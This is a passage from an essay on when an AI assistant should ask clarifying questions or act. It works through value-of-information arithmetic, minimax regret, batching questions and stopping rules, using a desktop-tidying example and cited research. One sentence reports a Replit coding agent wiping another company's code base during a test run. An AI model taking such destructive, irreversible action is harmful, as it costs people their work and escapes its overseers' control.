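Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, offer a way around this. They give each plan a *decision region*, the set of readings for which it would succeed, and allow the regions to overlap. The program tries to rule out readings until all those left fall in a single region, without having to identify the true one. In one of their examples, a person wants any film in a particular genre, so the search can end once every film consistent with the person's answers belongs to one genre.

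Applied to the desktop, what the assistant needs to ask depends on how large a loss still counts as success:

- If only a loss of 0 will do, each plan suits one reading and the assistant needs both answers.
- If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the layout no longer matters and the assistant has to ask only about deletion.
- If a loss of 2 is acceptable, either question is enough, because archiving in the right layout is never worse than that.
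- If a loss of 3 is acceptable, archiving suits every reading and the assistant can start work.

Decision regions don't require exact losses, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough. If users sometimes answer wrongly, even asking every available question cannot reduce the chance of error to zero (*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, 2016), so the assistant has to accept some small probability of choosing the wrong plan.

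### Two answers that matter only together

Golovin and colleagues found that choosing the question with the highest immediate value for the plan can also work badly, as can choosing the one that most reduces uncertainty about the plan. Both approaches look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions whose answers are useful only in combination.

Suppose two people share the desktop, and the assistant may delete the strays only if both agree. Each would agree with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other, so the chance that both would is 81 per cent. Leaving the layout aside, archiving is clearly the best plan, with an expected loss of 1.62. If the first person agrees, the chance that both do rises to 90 per cent, which is still too low to justify deleting. If the first person refuses, the assistant will archive as well, so the first answer on its own is worth nothing.

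Both answers together are worth 1.62. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 and the assistant asks the second person only when the first has agreed, the total penalty will average 0.95, leaving a net gain of 0.67. An assistant that considers one question at a time will never ask the first. Golovin and colleagues' method does give the first question credit, since the answer cuts 57 per cent of the weight on average. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate only one step ahead.

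### Planning for the worst case

At q = 1 per cent, asking about deletion causes a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of 1, so an assistant that minimises expected loss has no reason to prefer either asking or deleting the files without asking. Across a hundred such users, deleting without asking would cause a total loss of 100, all of it to one person who loses something important. Asking everyone would also cause a total loss of 100, spread over a hundred small interruptions. Most people would probably choose the interruption. Minimising expected loss would favour asking only if the loss from a wrong deletion were more than 100.

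The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule called *minimax regret*, which needs no probabilities. An assistant following it finds each plan's largest regret under any reading and chooses the plan for which that number is smallest. Regret here is the same as loss in the desktop table. The largest loss is 101 for deleting and 3 for archiving, so the assistant archives.

The rule can also rank questions. Asking about deletion lowers the worst case from 3 to 1, while asking about layout lowers it only to 2, so deletion again comes first. But with 1 subtracted for asking each question, the layout question now has a net value of 0 instead of −0.5.

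*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares two ways of asking people what a program should aim for. One keeps halving the widest remaining range of uncertainty, and the other chooses questions that bear on the plan the program currently favours. The second reduced regret faster. Minimax regret also produced much better plans than the older approach of maximising the worst-case payoff.

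In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh used minimax regret to choose questions that help a robot avoid harmful side effects. In their example, a user tells the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot treats anything it has no permission to change as off limits, and it asks questions to find a better route than the safe one it already has.

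The robot first works out the best route for each combination of permissions and notes which objects those routes would disturb. One of the boxes and one of the doors are never in the way, so the robot doesn't ask about them, however unsure it is of the user's wishes. It can then interrupt the user once to ask about a limited number of objects. For each possible batch of questions, the robot finds the combination of permissions under which that batch would fall furthest short of the best alternative batch. It picks the batch for which this shortfall is smallest.

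The researchers tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It found batches as good as those from an exhaustive search in less computing time. A simpler rule that builds the batch step by step did about as well for small batches but fell behind when the robot could ask about several objects and many were relevant.

A user who asks for a clean desktop has implicitly allowed the assistant to move files, just as the robot's user has allowed it to move around the room. Deleting files is more like walking on the carpet, so under Zhang and colleagues' rule the assistant would archive stray files unless it had explicit permission to delete them, whether the probability was 1 per cent or any other figure.

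Sometimes there is no safe plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot with two routes to its switch. Both routes disturb object A, one also disturbs B, and the other also disturbs C. The chance that disturbing an object is allowed is 50 per cent for A and 60 per cent each for B and C. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be allowed asks first about B or C and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with A reduces this to 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. Halving would also start with A, since its answer is the hardest to predict.

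The weakness of minimax regret is that it doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case may be. If only one user in a million needed the strays, an assistant following the rule would still archive them for all million users, at a total loss of about two million, to prevent a single loss of 100. The rule makes most sense when the damage is permanent and the safe plan loses little, as when there is a 1 per cent chance that the user needs the strays. Expected loss is the better guide for the layout, where a mistake is easy to undo.

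### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these losses and probabilities. The assistant cannot measure how much a lost contract would matter to this user, and its estimate of 90 per cent may be little more than a hunch. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably reliable when the models were guessing animals, but less so in medical diagnosis.

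Large errors in the estimates often leave the decision unchanged. With the original losses, and counting the question itself as a loss of 1, asking about deletion is worthwhile whenever the probability that the strays must be kept is between 1 and 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, the answer is worth 1.8 whether the loss from a wrong deletion is 20 or 20,000. The decision is more sensitive to the small losses. If archiving left a loss of 1 instead of 2, the answer would be worth 0.9, less than the loss from asking, and the assistant should just archive.

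Underestimating the probability is a more serious error than overestimating it. Suppose the true probability is 10 per cent but the assistant believes it is 0.5 per cent. It will delete without asking, with an expected loss of 10, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. If the true probability is 0.5 per cent and the assistant believes it is 10 per cent, it will ask, with a loss of 1, when deleting would have had an expected loss of 0.5. The first error adds 9 to the expected loss and the second adds 0.5, so an assistant that doubts its own estimate should lean towards asking.

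The assistant can also work with a range of probabilities, an approach statisticians call gamma-minimax. If q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the expected loss could be as high as 10 from deleting and 1.99 from archiving, while the loss from asking is 1 throughout the range. The assistant can therefore choose to ask without settling on a single estimate or planning for probabilities it has good reason to exclude.

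None of these calculations helps with a possibility the assistant hasn't considered. If it assumes that every old download is junk, q is 0 and the question about deletion appears to be worth nothing. Minimax regret has the same problem, since it covers only the readings the assistant has listed. The rule that everything is off limits without permission gives more protection, because the assistant can follow it without knowing why the user might object. It only has to recognise that deleting a file is a change the user may care about.

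## The case for asking several questions at once

So far, each question has counted as a burden of 1 on the user, whether the assistant asks it alone or with others. But someone who has already stopped work to read a question about deleting files doesn't have to stop again to read a second question about layout in the same message. If most of the burden comes from the interruption, the assistant should try to ask more each time it interrupts.

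A batch that contains the best single question, if the user answers it in full, can never tell the assistant less on average than that question alone. For two questions A and B,

gain(A and B) = gain(A) + gain(B, once A is known)

and the last term is never negative. The same holds for the value of information. Anyone who objects to batches therefore has to argue that the extra questions take too much effort, that some of them will turn out to be irrelevant, or that people will leave some unanswered.

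This guarantee compares a batch with asking one question and then acting. An assistant can learn more by asking the same number of questions one at a time.

### What a turn costs and what a question costs

Let r be the fixed burden of a turn, which includes the wait for a reply, the user's switch of attention, and any time an agent stands idle. Let p be the burden of reading and answering one question. A message with m questions then has a total burden of r + m × p. The table uses r = 0.8 and p = 0.2, which are again illustrative and add up to the 1 used so far for a single question.

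| What the assistant asks | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout only | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Deletion only | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Both, in one message | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Both, in separate turns | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Asking about both facts in one message is now the best option. Asking only about deletion is second best, and still much better than asking about both facts in separate turns.

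Once the assistant has decided to send a message, the user bears the fixed burden r whatever else the message contains. Another question therefore belongs in that message if its added value exceeds p, whereas a question sent on its own must be worth more than r + p. The layout question is worth 0.5, which is enough to include it in a message about deletion but not to send it separately.

A question should be valued by what it adds to the others in the message. A question about deleting duplicates might be worth 1.8 on its own, but it adds nothing to a message that already asks about the other strays if the user would give the same answer to both.

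In the desktop example, asking about both facts together is better than asking only about deletion whenever p is below 0.5, regardless of r. But r determines whether the assistant should ask at all. When p is 0.2, the deletion question is worth asking alone if r is below 1.6, and both questions are worth asking together if r is below 1.9. If r is between 1.6 and 1.9, an assistant that judged each question separately would ask neither, even though asking both would be worth the interruption.

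*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to measure how much of the user's attention an AI agent takes up. Each optional message to the user counts as 1 unit. A language model judge can add as much as 1 unit for reading effort and as much as 1 more for asking something of little value, such as a fact the agent could have looked up. The reading-effort score depends partly on whether the message bundles several requests. If two questions are both fully worth asking, one message containing them scores between 1 and 2 units, while two separate messages score at least 2.

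The researchers set these weights by hand and then compared the measure with human opinion. When two conversations had the same number of messages with questions and people had a preference, they agreed with the measure 75 per cent of the time about which took more effort. This supports counting badly written or unnecessary questions as extra effort. It doesn't show whether a second message takes more effort than a longer first one, because the conversations had the same number of messages with questions.

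The fixed overhead of asking also varies with circumstances. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for each period of delay, for notifying the person, and for the time the person spends answering. If no other agent is waiting and the person looks in during one period out of five, a reply takes five periods on average. A second question sent after that reply would take another five on average.

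Waiting matters less if the agent has something else to do. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and having more such work can make it better to ask earlier. An assistant tidying the desktop could list the duplicates while it waits to hear whether it may delete them. Each task in the model has only one missing fact, so the results aren't a direct test of batches, but they suggest that r will be highest when the user is away and the agent has run out of other work.

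### What the assistant loses by choosing in advance

The main theoretical objection to asking several questions at once is that the assistant must choose them all before hearing any answers. The *adaptivity gap* measures how much this can matter. It is the best expected result from choosing questions one at a time, divided by the best expected result from a set fixed in advance, with the same limit on the number of questions.

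Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that for a broad class of problems the best sequential strategy achieves at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as much as the best batch. Applied to questions, this means that asking the best batch achieves at least 63 per cent of what asking one at a time could. They also gave an example in which the loss is this large, so nobody can improve the figure without narrowing the class of problems.

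The gap leaves out the fixed penalty for each turn. With r at 0.8, asking five questions in five turns adds 3.2 more in penalties than asking them in one message. Even if the batch lost 37 per cent of the answers' value, it would still be better unless the answers were worth more than about 8.7 in total. Above that, asking one question at a time could be worth the extra turns.

The theorem has three conditions. First, extra answers must never make the result worse, which is true of the value of information before subtracting the burden of asking. Second, the answers must have diminishing returns, so that each one adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller one. This second condition fails for the desktop shared by two people, where neither person's permission is useful without the other's. Third, the answers must be independent.

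Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because one person's preferences tend to be related. For the thousand downloads in date order, an answer about one file settles the answers about many others, and a single batch did very badly there. On the desktop, deletion and layout are independent, so the assistant loses nothing by choosing both questions in advance.

Finding the best batch can also be difficult. Suppose the assistant builds a batch by repeatedly adding whichever question looks best, without seeing any answers. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that this method is guaranteed to achieve only about 32 per cent of the best result possible when asking one question at a time. The guarantee rises to 63 per cent if the assistant sees each answer before choosing the next question. A more elaborate algorithm for choosing a batch has a guarantee very close to 63 per cent.

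Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin (2015), in *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization*, also bounded the gap for independent yes-or-no answers. It is at most 1/τ, where τ is the probability of the least likely answer to any of the questions. This bound also applies when the limit is on something other than the number of questions, such as total reading time. The bound is 2 if both answers to every question are equally likely. With a question like the one about deletion, to which only one user in ten says no, the bound is 10, which is too loose to be very informative.

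Esfandiari and colleagues drop the independence condition and allow several rounds of questions. An assistant choosing k questions from a list of n can come arbitrarily close to the 63 per cent guarantee in a number of rounds proportional to log n × log k. They also show that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best sequential result.

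These results describe how the number of rounds grows, so they are of limited help in a short conversation. With a thousand possible questions and ten to ask, log₂ n × log₂ k is about 33 rounds, more than the ten it would take to ask them one at a time. With 500 to ask, it is about 90 rounds instead of 500. An assistant with four or five questions has to decide whether to ask them together based on how those particular questions are related.

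### Avoiding questions that overlap

Robotics researchers have developed practical ways to choose a batch of questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes a program that shows a person two possible movements, such as two ways of driving near another car, and asks which is better. The program uses the answers to estimate how much the person cares about speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. It asks ten of these questions at a time.

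Picking the ten individually most informative questions worked poorly because many were nearly identical. A method called successive elimination did better. It starts with the 200 most informative candidates, then repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten are left. In a simple simulated system, choosing questions one at a time still took fewer questions to reach a given accuracy than any batch method.

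The researchers wanted batches mainly to save computing time. Their program took between 79 and 189 seconds to produce each question when it chose them one at a time, but about 4 to 6 seconds per question in batches. They acknowledge that part of the difference arose because the batch methods picked from a list prepared in advance, while the other method ran a new search each time. A language model can write a question in seconds anyway, so a chat assistant would save little time by batching, and it would still have to avoid near-duplicate questions.

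Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later found that a method based on a mathematical tool called a determinantal point process beat the other batch methods in four of five simulated tasks. Roughly speaking, the method treats each question as an arrow. More informative questions have longer arrows, and similar questions have arrows that point in similar directions. The program looks for a set of arrows that spans a large volume, which requires questions that are informative and different from each other.

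An assistant that scored desktop questions separately could make the same mistake. It might fill its message with questions about deleting old downloads, screenshots and duplicates, and never ask about the layout. It would avoid this by recalculating how much each remaining question adds every time it chooses one, because a second question about deletion adds much less once the first is in the message.

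### Forms and questions asked at the start

Seeing several questions together can help people give answers that fit together. A user asked only about deleting stray files may refuse because some of them belong to old projects. If the same message also offers to sort files by project, the user may realise that those files could go into project folders and the rest could go in the bin. Users can also see how many questions there are and change an answer before replying.

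Forms work especially well when every field is required and no answer affects which other fields matter. To book a train, an assistant needs the origin, destination, date and number of passengers. With the same r and p as before, asking for these in four turns costs 4.0, compared with 1.6 in one message.

Amazon Web Services recommends asking several questions at once in Cloudscape Design System's *Follow-up questions* (2025), its guidance for designers. It suggests a form when the assistant needs several specific pieces of information, and guided choices when the questions change with earlier answers. In one example, a user wants to reduce server costs across several regions. The assistant gives some general strategies, then asks two numbered questions in the same message about the user's main goal and any constraints. For decisions with a large impact, the guidance recommends collecting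 details before showing a result. It also recommends asking few follow-up questions and letting users skip them. Amazon offers this as professional advice and cites no measurements to support it.

Other tools ask all their questions before answering, as Anthropic's coding agent does with its short forms. Dartmouth's *How do I use the Ask Questions tool to improve results?* describes an optional feature of the college's chat service that lets the model write a set of multiple-choice questions. The user can choose from the options, type a different answer or skip questions, and the tool adds the replies to the prompt before the model responds. The feature is meant to reduce the number of assumptions the model has to make.

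*Ask first, then answer* can also replace later corrections. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a very small trial of a system that questions users before passing their request to a language model. One participant spent five of twelve turns correcting the model's misunderstandings without the system, but made no corrections after going through three rounds of questions with it. The trial compared early questions with none, so it supports asking at the start but provides little evidence about how many questions to put in each message.

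In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for a single batch. Their assistant turns written descriptions of objects into computer-aided designs and asks about missing or contradictory dimensions. They assume that the user can correctly answer any clear question. If so, more rounds would only add delay and lengthen the conversation the model has to process, so the assistant should ask everything in one message and then produce the design.

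In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions about descriptions with more than one problem, and another language model played the user. Asking all the questions in one message resolved 78 per cent of the problems, while asking one question per round had resolved 74 per cent by the third round. The finished designs were about equally accurate. When the assistant could ask only one question in total, the average error was more than twice as large.

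The simulated user replied almost at once, so the test left out most of what makes an extra turn annoying for a person. The simulated user also never got tired or skipped a question, which favours batches. Missing dimensions are also nearly ideal for a form, since the assistant usually needs each one regardless of the others.

The case for combining questions is stronger when the number of turns is limited. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) reports tests capped at eight rounds, where each question could request only one item. Every method scored lower than in the main experiment, where one question could cover several items, because less information fitted under the cap. The two experiments differed too much for the size of the drop to mean much.

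But longer lists do not keep improving the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that success levelled off as the sets of questions grew, and that a smaller proportion of the questions could be answered at all. An assistant that adds questions just because it is already sending a message will eventually add some that are worth less than p.

An extra question may also distract people from the important one. On the desktop, adding the layout question raises the net value from 0.8 to 1.1, a gain of 0.3. An unanswered deletion question loses 1.8. If adding the layout question made more than one in six users skip the deletion question, the assistant would do better to ask only about deletion.

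### When the next question depends on the last answer

Batches are at their weakest when the answer to one question decides whether another matters. The cost model gives a way to judge these cases. Let s be the probability that a follow-up question will still be relevant after the user has answered the first question. Including it now costs p for certain. Holding it back costs r + p, but only if it turns out to be relevant. Including it is therefore cheaper if

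p < s × (r + p), or s > p/(r + p)

With r = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the assistant should include a follow-up if the chance that it will matter is more than 20 per cent, assuming it would be worth a separate turn if it did matter. If it wouldn't, the only alternative is to leave it out, so the assistant should include it when s times its value is greater than p.

Suppose the assistant has two follow-ups to the deletion question, each worth 3 when it applies. Whether to empty the bin matters only if the user agrees to the deletion, which has a probability of 0.9. Asking about the bin in the first message is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, compared with 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 for waiting. Where to put the archive matters only if the user refuses, which has a probability of 0.1. Asking about the archive in the first message is worth 0.1, compared with 0.2 for waiting. The assistant should therefore ask about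 the bin in the first message and about the archive only if the user refuses.

By the same arithmetic, batching can do better than the tree of follow-ups suggested. Asking all seven questions of a three-level tree in one message puts a burden of 2.2 on the user, compared with 3.0 for asking the three relevant ones in separate turns. But this assumes that an irrelevant question is no more of a burden than a relevant one, which is doubtful. Even on that assumption, separate turns are better with five levels, where the burden is 7.0 for one message with 31 questions and 5.0 for five turns with one question each.

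Dividing the five levels between two messages creates less burden than asking one question at a time or all of them at once. The assistant can first ask the seven questions in the first three levels, then the three questions that cover the remaining two levels of the branch the user chose. The burden is 2.2 for the first message and 1.4 for the second, or 3.6 in total.

Small batches also help with the thousand downloads. Asking about three evenly spaced files divides the possible cut-offs into four groups, and the answers identify the right one. Five rounds can distinguish 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities, which is enough. The fifteen questions in five turns cost 7.0, compared with 10.0 for halving one question at a time and about 201 for asking about every file in one message. On these numbers, no other division into rounds costs less.

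An assistant also needs to decide when to end a batch. *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) gives an algorithm that keeps adding questions as long as the next one's benefit, relative to the effort it takes, is at least a set fraction of that of the best question available when the batch began. It then collects the answers, updates its belief and starts a new batch. A high fraction makes the process nearly sequential, and lowering it produces larger batches and fewer rounds. In the desktop example, the layout question is worth 28 per cent as much as the deletion question, so the two would go in the same message if the fraction were one quarter but not if it were one half.

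The batches can vary in size. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small ones and making them larger, because the earliest answers are the most informative. A short first message also gives the user a chance to say that the assistant has misunderstood the whole request before it writes a long list of questions based on the misunderstanding.

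## The case for acting now: when no answer would change the plan

However it groups its questions, the assistant has to stop asking at some point and do the job. Sometimes no answer would change what it does next. More often an answer could change the plan, but the improvement would be too small to justify taking more of the user's time.

### The stopping rule

An assistant can decide whether to stop asking questions in two steps. It first checks whether one plan is best under every remaining interpretation of the request. If so, it acts, because no answer would change the plan. Otherwise it follows Dong and colleagues' rule and asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question's value exceeds that burden, it acts.

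The first step can apply while the assistant is still very unsure what the user wants. In the earlier example, the downloads are all six weeks old. A user who says no to deleting them could have any of seven age limits in mind, from two months to never. That leaves 2.8 bits of uncertainty, nearly twice the initial uncertainty about the whole desktop, but the assistant should keep the files under all seven limits.

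The second step applies to the desktop once the user has agreed to the deletion. Only the layout is still undecided, and the two options are equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 and asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should delete the strays, pick a layout and finish.

An answer may also fail to change the plan because the assistant can't rely on it. Suppose a fraction e of users answer the deletion question wrongly, whichever answer is true. If the assistant does what they say, it will sometimes delete files that had to be kept, at an expected loss of 0.1 × e × 100. It will also sometimes archive files the user wanted gone, at an expected loss of 0.9 × e × 2. The value of the question falls from 1.8 to

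1.8 − 11.8 × e

If one answer in twenty is wrong, the question is worth 1.21, still enough to justify asking it. If more than about 7 per cent of answers are wrong, the assistant should archive the strays without asking. Above about 15 per cent, the question is worth nothing, because archiving would be the better plan even if the answer were yes.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper first published in 1991, gave the general condition for a choice between acting and holding back. Let C be the loss from acting when it was wrong to, and B the loss from holding back when acting was right. Acting is the better plan when the probability that it is right exceeds

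p* = C/(C + B)

For deletion, C is 100 and B is 2, which gives the 98 per cent threshold from the original example. Evidence is worth nothing if no possible result would move the probability across p*.

### Where the idea comes from

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard statistical method fixed the number of firings in advance, perhaps at a thousand. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better, and the rest would be wasted. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who were working for the government at Columbia University, couldn't solve the problem and took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

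Wald's solution became known as sequential analysis. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides what risk of each kind of mistake is acceptable, which sets two cut-offs. If the evidence passes either cut-off, the investigator stops and takes the course of action it supports. Otherwise, the investigator collects another case.

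The deletion question has cut-offs of the same kind. With the original losses, it is worth asking only when the probability of permission is between 50 and 99 per cent. The upper cut-off rises to 99.9 per cent if the loss from a wrong deletion is 1,000 and falls to 80 per cent if that loss is 5.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended the theory to choices among several actions, with one cost for taking the wrong action and another for gathering evidence. For an assistant with a belief b, the lowest total it can expect, counting both losses and questions, is

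J(b) = min { L(b), min over questions [cost + Σ P(answer) × J(b after that answer)] }

where L(b) is the expected loss of the best plan if the assistant acts now. It should act when L(b) is the smaller of the two terms. The stopping rule above simplifies this by putting L in place of J on the right-hand side. In other words, it values each question as if the assistant were going to act straight after the answer.

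Wald's observations were mostly repetitions, such as one more pair of firings, whereas an assistant's questions are all different and a single truthful answer can settle a fact. But *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) also allows for several observations in one stage. Wald noted that in agricultural experiments each observation can take so long that making them one at a time would leave the result almost worthless. An assistant whose user replies once a day has the same reason to send several questions together.

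### Fixed counts and confidence thresholds

A developer could avoid these calculations by having the assistant ask a set number of questions. According to *CaRT* (2025), a paper on training models to stop at the right time, OpenAI's research tool Deep Research asks only one question. Another common approach is to have the assistant keep asking until it is confident enough or entropy falls below a chosen level.

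The table compares these rules under three sets of losses. The first column uses the original numbers. In the second, the strays have a backup, so a wrong deletion is a loss of 5 instead of 100. In the third, other people rely on how the files are organised, so a wrong layout is a loss of 10 instead of 1. Each figure is the expected loss plus 1 for each question asked, with every question sent in its own turn.

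| Rule | Original losses | Strays backed up | Layout matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 2.3 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Always ask the most valuable question, then act | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Always ask both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask until 90% sure of each fact | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Ask while a question is worth more than it costs | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Each of the simpler rules does worse than the value rule in at least one column, because the number of questions worth asking changes from one to none to two. In the original desktop case, only the deletion question is worth asking, but the 90 per cent rule makes the assistant ask only about the layout because it is already 90 per cent sure that it may delete the strays. If it then acted on the most likely reading instead of archiving, its total in the first column would be 11. An assistant that asks the most informative question first and stops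 when less than half a bit of entropy remains would also ask only about the layout, since the deletion question accounts for only 0.47 bits. A stricter threshold would make it ask both questions in all three cases.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two guessing games played by a language model. A correct animal was worth 1, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. With a 90 per cent confidence threshold, the model stopped after nine medical questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, although another question was still worth 0.70. Under the value rule, it continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

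The threshold had the opposite effect in the animal game. Under the value rule, the model stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca with only 55 per cent confidence. It needed seventeen questions to reach 90 per cent confidence in the same guess. The researchers picked these games as illustrations, so the games provide little evidence of how often a threshold leads to either mistake.

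The results over many games are more mixed. With GPT-4.1, the best fixed number of questions was ten when the penalty per question was 0.05, and twenty, the most tested, when it was 0.01. At the lower penalty, always asking twenty questions scored 14.40 and the value rule scored 14.14. A developer who knows the penalty in advance and can test several settings may do as well with a fixed number of questions, but would have to repeat the tests whenever the penalty or the stakes changed.

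With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value rule beat every tuned alternative when the penalty per question was between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.10 it lost to a 50 per cent confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. The model must have been asking questions that were worth less than the penalty, probably because it overestimated the value of the answers. Choosing the question with the highest of several rough estimates makes this worse, because that question is often the one the model has overrated most.

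### Plans that can be undone

The assistant needs to ask so few questions about the desktop largely because it can archive the stray files. In the earlier example without an archive, the deletion question was worth 10 instead of 1.8.

The less a reversible plan inconveniences the user, the less reason the assistant has to ask. Making the archive folder easy to find and delete would help. Deleting it automatically after a month would also help, but would only postpone the irreversible step.

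Assistants can often make a plan reversible, for example by copying a project before editing it or saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. To show the damage agents can do without such precautions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a coding agent made by Replit that wiped another company's code base during a test run. If a recent copy is stored where the agent can't reach it, people can recover the work after a mistake like that, though recovery takes time.

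### Drafts and stated assumptions

A first attempt can also get the assistant the information it would have asked for, because the user may correct the result. Anthropic's instruction that Claude try an ambiguous query before asking for clarification works this way. The assistant could sort the desktop by date and say, "I've sorted these by date, but I can group them by project if you prefer."

Let e be the probability that the attempt is wrong, v the probability that the user notices in time to fix it, k the burden of correcting it, and M the loss if the mistake stands. The expected loss from making an attempt is

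e × (v × k + (1 − v) × M)

For the layout, e is 0.5 and the user will almost certainly notice, so v is close to 1. If asking for the other layout is a burden of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.3, compared with a burden of 1 for asking beforehand. The loss is lower partly because only users who got the wrong layout have to correct it, whereas a question has to be answered by everyone.

The same approach is riskier for the stray files. Suppose the assistant moves them to a bin that empties after thirty days, and restoring them carries a burden of 1. One user in ten needs them. If 90 per cent of those users notice in time, the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.09, slightly more than the burden of asking. If only half notice, it is 5.05. Using the bin is better than asking only if at least 91 per cent notice in time. If the assistant deletes the files permanently, the expected loss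 is 10.

Stating an assumption makes a mistake easier to notice. "I've put 43 files in the bin, including contract-scan.pdf, and it empties on the 30th" gives the user a much better chance of catching one than "I've tidied your desktop." But many mistakes are hard to see even when the assistant describes its work honestly. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet total may not know that it should exclude refunds, and will accept a plausible figure. Here v is low, and if the figure matters, the assistant should ask first. The assistant could also list files and wait for approval before deleting them, but that is a question and takes a turn like any other.

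When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant estimates the value of acting, it adds the expected benefit of trying again after a correction and subtracts the burden of the correction. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, both when the first answer ended the conversation and when the user could correct it. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. With every other method they tried, both numbers went up.

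The test favoured acting first, because a wrong answer did no lasting harm and the user was a language model that had been given the intended meaning and corrected any answer it judged to have missed it. People who checked its decisions to accept or correct an answer agreed with 72 of 89. A real user who is busy or doesn't know the subject would probably let more mistakes through.

### Questions that are worth nothing on their own

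The stopping rule has the same flaw as any method that judges questions one at a time. This flaw already caused trouble when two people sharing the desktop both had to agree to a deletion, and the rule can fail even more completely when the assistant is choosing how to lay out their files. Suppose each person is equally likely to want files sorted by date or by project. The assistant should make one shared folder if their preferences agree and two separate folders if they differ. The wrong choice has a loss of 1.

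Without asking, the assistant has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, so its expected loss is 0.5. Learning only one person's preference doesn't help, because the other person is still equally likely to agree or disagree. Each question is therefore worth 0 on its own, but the two together are worth 0.5 because their answers remove the whole loss. If asking each question adds 0.1 to the loss, asking both gives a net gain of 0.3, but an assistant that follows the one-step rule asks neither.

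The full equation gives the right result. After the first answer, the assistant can act with an expected loss of 0.5 or ask again and learn the rest for a loss of 0.1, so J is 0.1. Before the first answer, it can act with an expected loss of 0.5 or ask, which adds 0.1 to the later J of 0.1. Asking gives the lower total, 0.2, so J is 0.2 and the assistant should ask.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns, even in very simple probability models. They explain that a decision maker may need several observations before changing course. If one user in five answers the deletion question wrongly, for example, the assistant needs two independent yeses before deleting is the better plan. One answer alone is then worth nothing, but being able to ask twice is worth 0.75. The assistant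 would ask the second question only after a yes to the first, so asking is worthwhile if each question asked subtracts less than about 0.43 from that value. If each subtracts 1, asking isn't worthwhile, and the one-step rule correctly has the assistant stop.

The flaw may not often matter. Heckerman and colleagues mention a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which considering one test at a time did not significantly reduce accuracy. The risk is greatest when a plan needs several people's agreement, or when no single answer could change the current plan by itself.

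### Looking further ahead

The assistant can often rule out this problem with a quick check. Knowing exactly what the user wants could save no more than the expected loss of the current plan. If even the least burdensome question would add at least as much loss as that, no series of questions can be worth asking. Once the user has agreed to delete the strays, the remaining expected loss is 0.5 and a question would add 1, so the assistant can safely stop. With the shared folders, the expected loss is 0.5 and a question would add only 0.1, so the assistant should look further before deciding not to ask.

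Heckerman and colleagues proposed a way of doing this for medical tests that takes little computation. Their program first looks for a single test worth more than its cost. If there is none, it ranks the tests by value minus cost and calculates the net value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test on the list, waits for the result and repeats the calculation. With ten tests, it evaluates at most ten groups instead of all 1,023 possible ones.

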